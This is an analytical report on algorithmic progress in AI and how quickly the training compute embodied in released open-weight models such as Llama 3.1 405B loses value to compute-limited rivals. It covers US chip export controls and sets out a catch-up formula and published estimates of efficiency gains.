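# Algorithmic progress and how quickly the compute embodied in a released AI model loses value

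## Released weights and the training compute behind them

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability. Better model designs, data and training methods all contribute to it. It matters for policy on open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and run. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialized chips running for months, and the United States restricts the sale of those chips to China and some other countries. A company that publishes such a model gives everyone the result of that computation, including developers who could not have carried it out themselves. How long this advantage lasts depends partly on how quickly the computation needed to train an equal model falls.

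### What a developer publishes

A large language model predicts the next token in a text through a long series of arithmetic steps, mostly multiplications and additions. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. The model multiplies its input by numbers called weights, or parameters, which start out random. During training, a program runs text through the model, measures how far each prediction was from the actual next token, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens, the weights contain what the model has learned.

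Training a model produces a file of weights. The file for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in July 2024, contains 405 billion weights and takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model or train it further, and Meta cannot take the file back.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that went into producing the weights. The usual unit is the FLOP, for floating-point operation, and the usual estimate is:

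training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about 6 operations per weight for each token. Two of these are in the forward pass, where the model processes the token using each weight in about one multiplication and one addition. The training program then works backwards through the model to find how much each weight contributed to the error. This backward pass takes about four operations per weight, twice as many as the forward pass, because the program has to calculate corrections for the intermediate values passed between layers as well as for the weights. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

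This figure is rough because it leaves out the computation that relates tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only a fraction of their weights on any one token, only the active weights count. The formula also covers a single training run and excludes the experiments and abandoned attempts that came before it. It omits later training too, and this omission has grown more important. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. The operations used for those techniques belong in the total, but developers seldom publish how many there were.

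Running a trained model requires only the forward pass, which takes two operations per weight per token. A 1,000-token answer from Llama 3.1 405B therefore takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations, and the training run took as many operations as 47 billion such answers. Meta reported that training took about 31 million chip-hours on a cluster of up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A single server with eight H100s can run the trained model if its weights are rounded to one byte each.

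Because of that gap, publishing a model's weights in effect gives away computation. The embodied compute of a released model is the training compute that a holder of the weights no longer has to use. The holder still needs compute for every answer, and serving millions of users or running thousands of automated agents takes a great many chips. Newer methods increase that need, such as what Bengio and colleagues call "inference-time scaling", in which a model uses more computing power on intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. A developer short of chips can therefore skip the training but is still short of chips for running the model.

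### Chip controls and published weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Department of Commerce that administers export licenses, began its current campaign to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in October 2022. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes a strategy built on four "chokepoints" where the United States and its allies held a technological lead: chips, the machines that make them, the parts for those machines, and design software. A leading rationale was China's use of AI for military modernization and surveillance. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the larger aim is to limit how much compute China-based companies can get for developing and deploying frontier models, the most capable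 models of their time.

The US both loosened and tightened its chip export controls in 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS had also held since 2009 that renting out computing power over a network was not an export. As Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains, the controls therefore allowed a data center abroad to serve customers to whom the same chips could not be shipped without a license. In November, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) began requiring exporters to get a license for chips that they know will go to a data center supplying significant computing power to companies based in China or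 other countries under a US arms embargo.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, the export rules' measure of chip power. An H100 rates a little under 16,000 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At the pace of Meta's own run, that many would take more than four and a half years to repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B. The threshold applies to each data center or linked group of data centers, so a customer might rent below it in several places, but it still gives a sense of the scale at which the controls take effect. In this report, a compute-limited rival is a developer or state that cannot buy or rent as many advanced chips as the leaders.

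Published weights let others use a model without repeating its training. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy, reported on the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights. The report's foreign policy chapter, *Geopolitical Considerations*, warns that countries of concern could use such models to get AI of similar performance without spending as much on chips and other equipment. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, similarly warns that adversaries could use open models they lack the resources to build from scratch.

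NTIA noted that a company that skips the training can spend the money on product improvements or marketing, and a government that would have subsidized the training can spend on talent or other technologies. It added that foreign developers can study an open model's design and training methods, and that the original developer cannot see what they do with the weights because they run them on their own machines. NTIA said the marginal risk to overall military and intelligence research was unknown, as was the extent to which US open models support AI development in those developers' countries. One of its premises is also out of date. In 2024 many American open models were ahead of most closed models from other countries, but Chinese developers have since taken the lead in open-weight models.

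The US government once tried to control weights directly. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Gibson Dunn, it required a license to export the weights of closed models (models whose developers don't release the weights) trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, about 2.6 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. BIS based the threshold on training compute because it regarded this as "a reasonable proxy for the performance of an AI model". The rule exempted all published weights, regardless of compute, and closed models less powerful than the most powerful open one. In AGORA's archived copy, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the security guidelines for data centers end with a similar exemption for "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".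 A company would have needed a license to send a large enough closed model to one customer in Brazil, but not to post the same file on the internet for everybody. BIS knew this, and judged that the economic and social benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being.

The rule never operated, because on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it. A year later, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the rule was still legally in effect because the department had not gone through the steps to repeal it. The November 2026 rule on remote access repealed it. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule also deleted the control-list entry for model weights, so the list now has no entry for them, even for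 closed models.

### The reply from algorithmic progress

One reply to NTIA's worry is that the compute needed to reach any fixed capability keeps falling. If it falls fast enough, a rival could soon train a model as capable as the released one on the chips it already has. On this view, the release gives the rival that capability sooner, perhaps by only months. Suppose, for illustration, that the required compute halved every year. A rival with a quarter of the original compute could then match the released model after two years without using it.

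The Diffusion Rule already used such periods to set some of its limits. It sorted countries into three tiers, and the middle tier covered most of the world, including some close US allies such as Israel. Gibson Dunn reports that for data-center operators from that tier, BIS capped computing clusters at about twelve months, or one generation, behind what it expected the most advanced models to need. The firm also expected BIS to raise the 10²⁶ threshold over time as training runs grew. Algorithmic progress also affects which models such a threshold covers, because training a model of the same ability takes fewer operations each year and can fall below the threshold.

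Training also gets easier because chips improve, so a dollar buys more operations, and because companies spend more dollars. Neither trend counts as algorithmic progress. Both raise the number of operations a developer can afford, whereas algorithmic progress lowers the number it needs. The difference matters a good deal for a compute-limited rival. Chip controls can slow its access to better hardware, but if it learns of a better training method, they do not stop it from training with fewer operations.

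DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained in 2022, shows how large a gain can come from method alone. It had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which by the formula above took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. That was not much more than the 5 × 10²³ used for DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was clearly the better model. The main change was in how DeepMind divided the compute between the size of the model and the amount of text.

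NTIA's own chapter contains a small piece of evidence for the reply. It cites a comment from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that leading Chinese labs had used the design and training process of Meta's Llama models to train their own models with similar performance. Those labs had the chips to do the training themselves. This is limited evidence, though, because Llama 2, the version NTIA had in mind, took about 8 × 10²³ operations to train, roughly a forty-fifth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B a year later. A lab that can repeat a run of that size may not be able to repeat a leading one. The labs had also learned the method from Meta's publications, so their training was not wholly independent of the release.

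The term "algorithmic progress" covers two rates that are easy to confuse. The first is catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached. If a model took 10²⁵ operations to train and an equally good one takes 10²⁴ a year later, catch-up progress has cut the required compute tenfold. The second is frontier progress, which is how much further better methods push the best models. In the same example, it is the improvement the leading developer would get by using 10²⁵ operations again with the newer methods. If every improvement worked equally well for everyone and at every scale, the developer's new model would be as good as one that the old methods could have produced only with 10²⁶ operations, and the two rates would be the same.

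A follower trying to match an existing model has some advantages over the leader that built it. The follower knows that the target is reachable and often knows which tests people will use to judge success. It may also be able to train on the outputs of a stronger model, a technique called distillation, which the leader can't use because it has no stronger model to copy from. However, some innovations save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, which favors whoever owns the largest clusters.

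Catch-up progress is the relevant rate for estimating how long a released model keeps its value, because it affects how soon a rival could produce an equally capable model. The frontier rate affects how far ahead the leaders will be by then. A rival might match a released model within a year and still trail the leaders by as much as before.

### Replacement cost and use value

The reply also assumes that a model should be valued at its replacement cost, which is the compute or money someone would need today to train an equal one. Algorithmic progress lowers that cost every year. A model also has use value, which is what it can do for whoever runs it, regardless of its replacement cost. Weights do not wear out, so a model that can sort intercepted signals or find flaws in software when it is released can do the same work on the same inputs five years later, even if by then a small company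 could train its equal in a week.

Use value can also fall, but for other reasons. Defenders may fix the software flaws the model could find, or a better model may become available for free, after which few people would use the old one. A better free model can reduce the old model's use value even when its replacement cost has hardly changed.

NTIA's worry has two parts. The sentence about semiconductor investments concerns replacement cost, which rapid algorithmic progress directly addresses. The same chapter also lists military uses such as target recognition, weapon coordination and drone swarms, where the concern is what the model lets a foreign army do and how soon. A fall in replacement cost reduces how much sooner the release gives the army these capabilities, but it does not undo anything the army did with the model in the meantime.

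The Diffusion Rule's second exemption, for closed models weaker than the best open model, makes sense only in terms of use value. Such a model might still have been expensive to train again, but anyone who could download a better one for free would have had little reason to steal it.

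## How to calculate what a release is worth in months

The cost of training a model equal to a released one falls every year, so a rival with limited compute can eventually train one. The delay depends on how far short of the required compute the rival starts and how quickly it closes the gap. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model of how capabilities spread as training gets cheaper. With a few more steps, that model gives an estimate of the delay in months.

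### Why capabilities spread while leaders stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues treat training as two conversions. A developer turns money into operations, and the quality of the available chips determines how many operations a dollar buys. It then turns the operations into performance, and the quality of its algorithms determines how good a model they produce. In symbols, an investment i buys a compute budget b = f_h(i), and that budget yields performance p = f_a(b), so that:

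p = f_a(f_h(i))

Chips and algorithms both improve over time, so the same investment yields higher performance each year. Performance here means something directly measurable, such as a language model's error in predicting text. Capability means what the model can do in the world, such as solving coding problems. Performance rises smoothly with compute, but capabilities may appear abruptly.

Their example is image recognition. Training a program to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They cite estimates that the compute needed for this task halved every nine months and that the performance per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years. Together, those trends would cut the cost about 160-fold over four years (40-fold from algorithms and fourfold from chips), close to the actual fall of more than 200-fold.

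On a graph of performance against investment, better chips or algorithms move the curve up and to the left. The leftward shift is called the access effect, because more developers can reach a given performance when it takes less investment. The upward shift is called the performance effect, because a given investment buys higher performance. Both terms come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which applied them to the amount of data training requires. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses them to measure algorithmic progress.

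Pilz and colleagues imagine three developers: a large investor at the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual with very little compute. A model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a threshold that none of them can reach yet. As efficiency improves, the large investor passes the threshold first and for a while is the only one with the capability. The company passes it later, and eventually the individual does too. By then the large investor is well past the threshold.

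The leader stays ahead because better methods help it too. Suppose it has 100 units of compute and a follower has 10. If a tenfold improvement in methods benefits both equally, those budgets become worth 1,000 and 100 of the old units. The follower can now train the leader's old model, but the leader still has ten times as much compute. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, applies this reasoning to Chinese and open-model developers.

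A lead in compute matters less where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so the leader gains almost nothing from further progress and others can catch up. Usefulness can also reach a ceiling before accuracy does. For example, a voice-controlled device that accepts only a fixed list of commands does not become more useful when it recognizes rare words better. On such tasks, a rival can close the gap by downloading a model that is already at the ceiling.

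In zero-sum competition, where value comes only from beating an opponent, even a small lead can bring most of the reward. Pilz and colleagues give algorithmic trading and court cases as examples. In such cases, a rival with a released model may gain little from it if the leader has kept a better one for itself. But this does not hold in every contest. They warn that some capabilities may favor the attacker. For example, even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone developed with a somewhat weaker one.

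The Capability X example assumes that developers can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues later drop this assumption and say that publishing a model's parameters causes "immediate, irreversible diffusion" of its capabilities. The company and the individual then get Capability X on the same day, without waiting for training to get cheaper. Governments and companies lose what the paper calls the critical period, the time they have to prepare defenses between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users.

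### The depreciation rule

The access effect leads to a formula for the length of that period, which Pilz and colleagues do not estimate. Their model combines the efficiency of chips and algorithms into a single measure. Export controls restrict chips but not algorithms, so it helps to separate the two and count operations instead of dollars.

Let C be the training compute of the released model. Let g be the annual efficiency factor, which is how many times less training compute the same capability needs after one year. An equal model then takes C/g operations after one year and C/g² after two. After t years:

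replacement cost = C / g^t

If g is 3, the compute needed to train a replacement for Llama 3.1 405B falls from 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ after a year and 4.2 × 10²⁴ after two.

Now let B be the largest training run that the rival could carry out on the day the leader finishes the model, and let h be the factor by which this budget grows each year. A rival with a fixed budget has an h of 1. After t years the rival can afford B × h^t operations, and it can train an equal model once that amount reaches the replacement cost:

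B × h^t = C / g^t

Multiplying both sides by g^t and dividing by B gives (g × h)^t = C/B. The rival starts with a gap of C/B and closes it by a factor of g × h every year. Taking natural logarithms and solving for t gives the number of years until it can match the model:

T = ln(C/B) / ln(g × h)

If the leader publishes the model as soon as training ends, the rival gets the capability T years earlier than it could have by training its own model. If methods don't improve and the rival's budget doesn't grow, g × h is 1 and the rival never catches up on its own.

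Because T depends on the logarithm of the compute gap, it is fairly insensitive to the gap's size. A rival with a hundredth of the leader's compute needs only twice as long as one with a tenth. T can still differ greatly between recipients, so whether a release is worth only months depends heavily on who receives it. If g is 3 and budgets are fixed, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute needs about two years, while a small research group with a ten-thousandth needs over eight.

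### A rival with a tenth of the compute

A tenfold gap is roughly realistic for Chinese developers. Epoch AI found that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The gap between single facilities is similar. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data center. These figures cover all uses of compute, so they are only a rough guide to the size of a single training run.

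The table below gives T for such a rival at several rates of algorithmic progress, along with the halving time for each g. The halving time is the number of months in which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by half, and it equals 12 × ln 2 / ln g.

| Annual efficiency factor (g) | Halving time | T with a fixed budget | T with a budget growing 4× a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no algorithmic progress) | none | never | 20 months |
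| 1.6 | 18 months | 59 months | 15 months |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 25 months | 11 months |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 12 months | 7.5 months |
| 60 | 2 months | 7 months | 5 months |

Published estimates range from at least 3× to 60× per year. The best-known historical figure is 3×. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives 10× as its best guess, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 60× as its high figure.

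For example, in the cell where g is 3 and the rival's compute budget grows fourfold a year, the rival closes the gap by a factor of 12 a year, so T is ln 10 / ln 12, or 0.93 years (about 11 months). If the released model were Llama 3.1 405B, the compute needed to replace it would by then have fallen to about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, and the rival's budget would have risen from 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations to the same figure.

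The release is worth most on the first day, when it gives this rival ten times as much training compute as its own largest run could use. Six months later, training an equal model would take only 2.9 times as much compute as the rival's largest possible run.

If the rival's compute budget is fixed, the release is worth almost five years at the lowest g above 1 and seven months at the highest. If the budget grows, the same values of g give 15 months and five months. The exact value of g therefore matters much less when the rival's compute is expected to grow quickly.

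The top row shows why, and I think it is the most important row for policy.

Even with no algorithmic progress, a rival whose budget grows fourfold a year catches up in 20 months by adding chips. Part of the apparent depreciation therefore comes from the rival's growing chip supply, which export controls aim to limit. Because the logarithm of g × h is log g + log h, the growing budget's share of the speed at which the rival closes the gap is log h / (log g + log h). With h at 4, that share is 56% if g is 3 and 25% if g is 60.

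Epoch AI published a real example, using data from January 2025. The training compute of leading Chinese language models was growing 2.9-fold a year. At that rate, they would need about two years to reach the level models from elsewhere had already reached. This calculation ignores algorithmic progress, so it corresponds to a g of 1 and a starting gap of about 8.4-fold.

A budget growing fourfold a year is somewhat high for a compute-limited rival. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising at that rate, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI's is rising threefold. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, so the computing power bought by a rival with a constant share of those sales would grow at the same rate. Performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. A rival that spent the same amount every year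 and could buy at market prices would have an h of about 1.5 and would need 18 months to catch up at a g of 3.

Export policy can change h considerably. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028. Export controls affect T most when algorithmic progress is slow. If they cut the growth of the rival's budget from fourfold to twofold a year, T rises from 11 months to 15 when g is 3, but only from five months to six when g is 60.

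### Delayed releases and steady streams

A developer can also keep a model private for d months before publishing its weights. The rival's methods improve and its budget may grow in that time, so the release is worth T − d months, or nothing if d is longer than T. With a g of 3 and a budget growing fourfold a year, a six-month delay cuts the value of the release from 11 months to five. With a g of 60 and the same budget growth, that delay leaves the release worth nothing, because the rival could have trained an equal model a month before the release. For a rival with a fixed budget and a g of 1.6, the delay has little effect, cutting the value from 59 months to 53.

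But leading developers seldom publish just one model. Suppose a leader publishes every new model d months after training it, and the rival's compute grows as fast as the leader's, so that without the releases the rival would always be T months behind. The rival can download any of the leader's models that is at least d months old, so its lag is the smaller of d and T. If T is 11 months and d is three, the rival trails by three months instead of 11 for as long as the releases continue.

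The months gained from successive releases are not cumulative. Ten releases that are each worth eight months keep the rival eight months ahead of where it would otherwise have been, not 80, because each new model makes the last one obsolete. The advantage from a single release would run out after eight months, but continual releases sustain it, even if each one matters only briefly.

If the leader stops publishing, the rival still has the last published model. Its lag then grows by a month every month until it reaches T, when the rival's own training catches up with the model it downloaded. This takes T − d months, or eight in the example, so a decision to stop publishing has its full effect only after that time. The lag also grows between regular releases. If the leader publishes every six months, the rival's lag rises from three months to nine, then drops back to three with the next release.

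The result changes if the leader's compute grows faster than the rival's. In Epoch AI's data from January 2025, training compute grew 4.8-fold a year outside China and 2.9-fold in China, so the gap widened by a factor of about 1.7 each year. If g is 3, that adds nearly three months to T every year, and each new release is worth more to the rival than the last. The trend may not have continued. In April 2026 Epoch AI guessed, without much confidence, that the overall compute gap had not changed much over time, though it saw reasons to expect the gap to widen in the next few years.

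### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes the rival learns of every improvement in method as soon as it exists. Pilz and colleagues make the same assumption at first, then question it because leading developers have become reluctant to publish their methods. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about these for GPT-4 in 2023. A rival that has a fixed budget and learns of each improvement m months late needs m months longer to catch up. A growing budget shortens this delay, since the rival keeps adding chips while it waits. With a g of 3 and fourfold budget growth, learning of every improvement six months late adds less than three months to T.

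A single value of g also implies that an innovation saves the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones. Epoch AI represents this as two parallel lines on a graph of capability against compute. If the savings are larger in large runs, a g estimated from the leaders' models is too high for a rival with a tenth of their compute. Progress may also be uneven. Pilz and colleagues note in the 2025 conference version of their paper that algorithmic improvements usually come as separate innovations rather than as a smooth trend, so a rival might catch up well before or after the calculated date.

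T is the time until the rival can start a suitable training run, so it leaves out the run itself, for which Epoch AI uses a rough figure of three months. Adding three months makes little difference to an estimate of 59 months, but it raises an estimate of five by more than half. The rival could also make up for a shortage of chips by running them for longer. Training for nine months instead of three would triple B. At a g of 3 and a fixed budget, this would let the rival start a year earlier and finish six months earlier. At a g of 10 it would gain nothing, because it would start only about six months earlier and the run would take six months longer. Epoch AI similarly concludes that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile.

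B must also be comparable with C, which covers only the final training run. Epoch AI estimated that such runs took about 10% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on compute for research and development in 2024. Most of the rest went on experiments, basic research and generating training data. A rival that has to do similar work cannot use all its chips for one run, so using its total computing capacity for B would make T too short. If the rival can learn from the leader which experiments succeeded, it can put a larger share of its capacity into the final run.

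Finally, the formula treats capability as a single number, but models have different strengths. A rival might match a released model's average test score and still be worse at finding software flaws, which could be the ability that made the release worrying. The compute needed for that ability may fall faster or slower than the compute needed for the average score, in which case T would differ between the two.

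## Statistical estimates from large sets of models

The annual efficiency factor g has to come from historical data. Newer models are better partly because developers trained them with more compute and partly because methods improved. Statistical studies usually estimate how much improvement the extra compute alone would have brought, then attribute the rest to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that economists measure productivity in much the same way, as the part of economic growth that extra labor and capital don't explain.

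Suppose that, among models from the same year, ten times as much training compute adds 10 points to a test score, and that a model from this year scores 5 points higher than one from last year that used the same compute. A year of better methods then raises the score as much as multiplying compute by 10^(5/10), so g is about 3.2. If ten times the compute added only 2.5 points, the same yearly gain would match the effect of two tenfold increases in compute, and g would be 100. The estimate depends heavily on how much compute helps when methods stay the same, and much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in this number.

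A simpler approach is to pick one score and track the least compute anyone needed to reach it, but the result can depend heavily on the score chosen. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu show this for image recognition in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). At 60% accuracy on ImageNet, the required compute halved every 7.7 months, a g of about 3. At 88%, roughly the best result of the time, it halved every 0.67 months, which would be a g of about 250,000. Erdil and Besiroglu preferred to fit a single formula to all the models, and later researchers applied this method to language models.

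### A scaling law with a time term

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, started from the scaling law that DeepMind had published with Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as N grows and the third shrinks as D grows, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became.

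Ho and colleagues then assumed that better methods make a model behave as if it had more parameters and more data than it really has, by a percentage that compounds every year:

N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y is the model's publication date and Y₀ is a reference year. When N and D are replaced with their effective values, the data term becomes (B/D^β) × e^(−β_year(Y − Y₀)), and β′ equals β_year/β. As in the example above, this ratio is the yearly gain with data held fixed, divided by the effect of more data.

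Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add. If H is the halving time for compute, and H_N and H_D are the doubling times of effective parameters and effective data, then 1/H = 1/H_N + 1/H_D. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, the compute needed for a given loss would halve every eight months.

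The data came from about 200 papers, plus 25 models that Ho and colleagues tested themselves. They assembled over 400 models and could use 231 of them, dating from 2012 to 2023 and spanning more than eight orders of magnitude in compute. The tests were WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper text. Both measure only how well a model predicts text, but researchers had used them long enough to compare models across a decade.

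Ho and colleagues chose among about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and checking how well each version predicted it from the others. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a g of 2.7, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3, and is the source of the well-known figure of 3× a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still includes this estimate among those it uses to set its baseline.

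At a halving time of 8.4 months, a rival with a fixed budget and a tenth of the leader's compute would take 28 months to catch up (T), with a range of 15 to 48 months.

The estimate is an average over a decade and is less reliable for any particular case. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, it implies a 22,000-fold saving, but Ho and colleagues found no saving as large as 10,000-fold in their data. They caution that their work isn't compelling evidence that a very small model could match a much larger one by using every modern method. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so it contributed more to the improvement than algorithms did.

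Progress was also uneven. The transformer, a model design introduced by Google researchers in 2017 and now used in nearly all language models, cut the compute needed by about 7× (95% interval 3× to 46×), equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. A saving of that size would by itself close most of a tenfold gap, so when a rival catches up depends a good deal on whether there is another such discovery.

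### Why the published range grew

The March 2024 preprint gives a halving time of about eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The version that Ho and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS keeps the eight months but gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. The wider interval is odd at first sight, because a 90% interval should be narrower than a 95% one.

The preprint's range covers only the uncertainty within the preferred formula, while the conference paper's range pools the results of all the formulas in its final comparison. The pooled median is 7.5 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months (labeled 90% in the abstract and 95% in the body). For the preferred formula alone, the conference paper reports 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3.

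The preprint also gave a pooled estimate from its ten best-fitting formulas of 7.8 months, with a range of 1.5 to 17.6 months. That range is nearly as wide as the later one, but the preprint's abstract didn't include it. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho, one of the two lead authors, attributes the wider interval to updated data. The new data did change the estimates, but most of the apparent change comes from which range each abstract quotes.

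The wider range is better to use here because nobody knows which formula is right. It gives a T of seven months to six years for the rival with a fixed budget and a tenth of the compute. If that rival's budget grows fourfold a year, the range for T narrows to five to 16 months. Ho and colleagues are skeptical of the very fast end of the wider range.

### Differences between laboratories

Pooling several formulas doesn't correct a mistaken assumption they all share. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that these formulas assume all laboratories have the same methods on a given date. But some laboratories have better methods than others, and each can decide how much compute to use after seeing how well its methods work in small experiments. Comparing large and small training runs from the same year then mixes the effect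 of compute with the effect of better methods.

The bias can make the estimated rate of algorithmic progress too low or too high. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes some of their advantage to the data and overestimates the effect of data. The estimated rate is then too low, because it is calculated by dividing by that effect. But a laboratory with very good methods might beat its competitors without a huge dataset and see no reason to collect one. In that case, the fit underestimates the effect of data, and the estimated rate is too high.

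Whitfill simulated both cases using the dates and dataset sizes from the original study. With a true rate of 45% a year, the fit gave 16.5% when data and quality of methods had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Some evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues' estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress is too high. Their fit gave a β of about 0.04, but experiments that keep the methods fixed and vary only the size of the run give around 0.37. Because the rate is calculated by dividing by β, a β nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high.

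This factor of nine applies to the growth rate, not to g itself, so a halving time of eight months would become six years and a g of 3 would become 1.13. For the rival with a tenth of the compute and a fixed budget, T would rise from 25 months to almost 19 years. If its budget grew fourfold a year, T would rise only from 11 months to 18.

Whitfill calls this "very much a first-pass argument", since the two values of β could differ for many reasons. One likely reason is that the experiments include the constant E, whereas Ho and colleagues dropped it from their preferred formula because they could not estimate it reliably from their data. An exponent fitted to the whole loss will be smaller than one fitted only to the part that more data can remove. If that part were a ninth of the total, an exponent of 0.37 would appear as about 0.04. The time term would shrink in the same proportion, so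 the ratio of the two, and therefore the estimated rate, would stay about the same. Ho and colleagues report that including E made no practical difference to the halving time. The ninefold correction is therefore probably much too large.

The objection still stands, and it applies to almost any estimate that uses released models instead of controlled experiments. Anson Ho called it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's newsletter, but he still thinks the compute needed for a fixed capability falls several-fold each year, partly because different approaches give similar answers. One check compares two OpenAI models trained with about the same amount of compute. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, gpt-oss-20b (2025) does much better than GPT-3 (2020), and the difference implies a g of 2 to 5. Both models come from the same company, so differences between laboratories can't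 explain the gap.

### One capability scale for many tests

Errors in predicting Wikipedia text say little about whether a model can write software or solve scientific problems. Tests of those skills exist, but the best models soon score near 100% on them, so no single test covers many years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and others at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gets around this by placing 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. It assumes that:

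score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%, and each test's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Fitting this formula to 1,324 scores puts the models on one scale, so even models that never took the same test can be compared. The fit uses no information about dates or compute. On this scale, GPT-4 from March 2023 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65, and the best models have gained about 0.55 units a year.

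The researchers then related capability to training compute:

C = k × ln F + b

C is a model's capability and F is its training compute. The slope k is how much capability rises as compute grows, and b represents the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach the same capability falls by a factor of g = e^(Δb/k).

To isolate k, they looked at families of models that a developer had trained at several sizes with the same methods and data. Only the compute changes within a family, which removes much of Whitfill's problem from the estimate of k. But only three families had enough data for the main analysis, so the estimate comes from 12 models, four per family, all made by Meta. The average k was 0.168. With that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, and g is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. A rival with a tenth of the compute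 would need 15 months to catch up on a fixed budget, or nine months with a budget growing fourfold a year.

The researchers give a range of 1× to 50× a year, and most of that uncertainty comes from k:

| Models used to estimate k | k | Annual efficiency factor (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 (1 to 10) |
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 (2 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 (7 to 50) |
| All models with compute estimates | 0.22 | 2.7 (1.1 to 6.5) |

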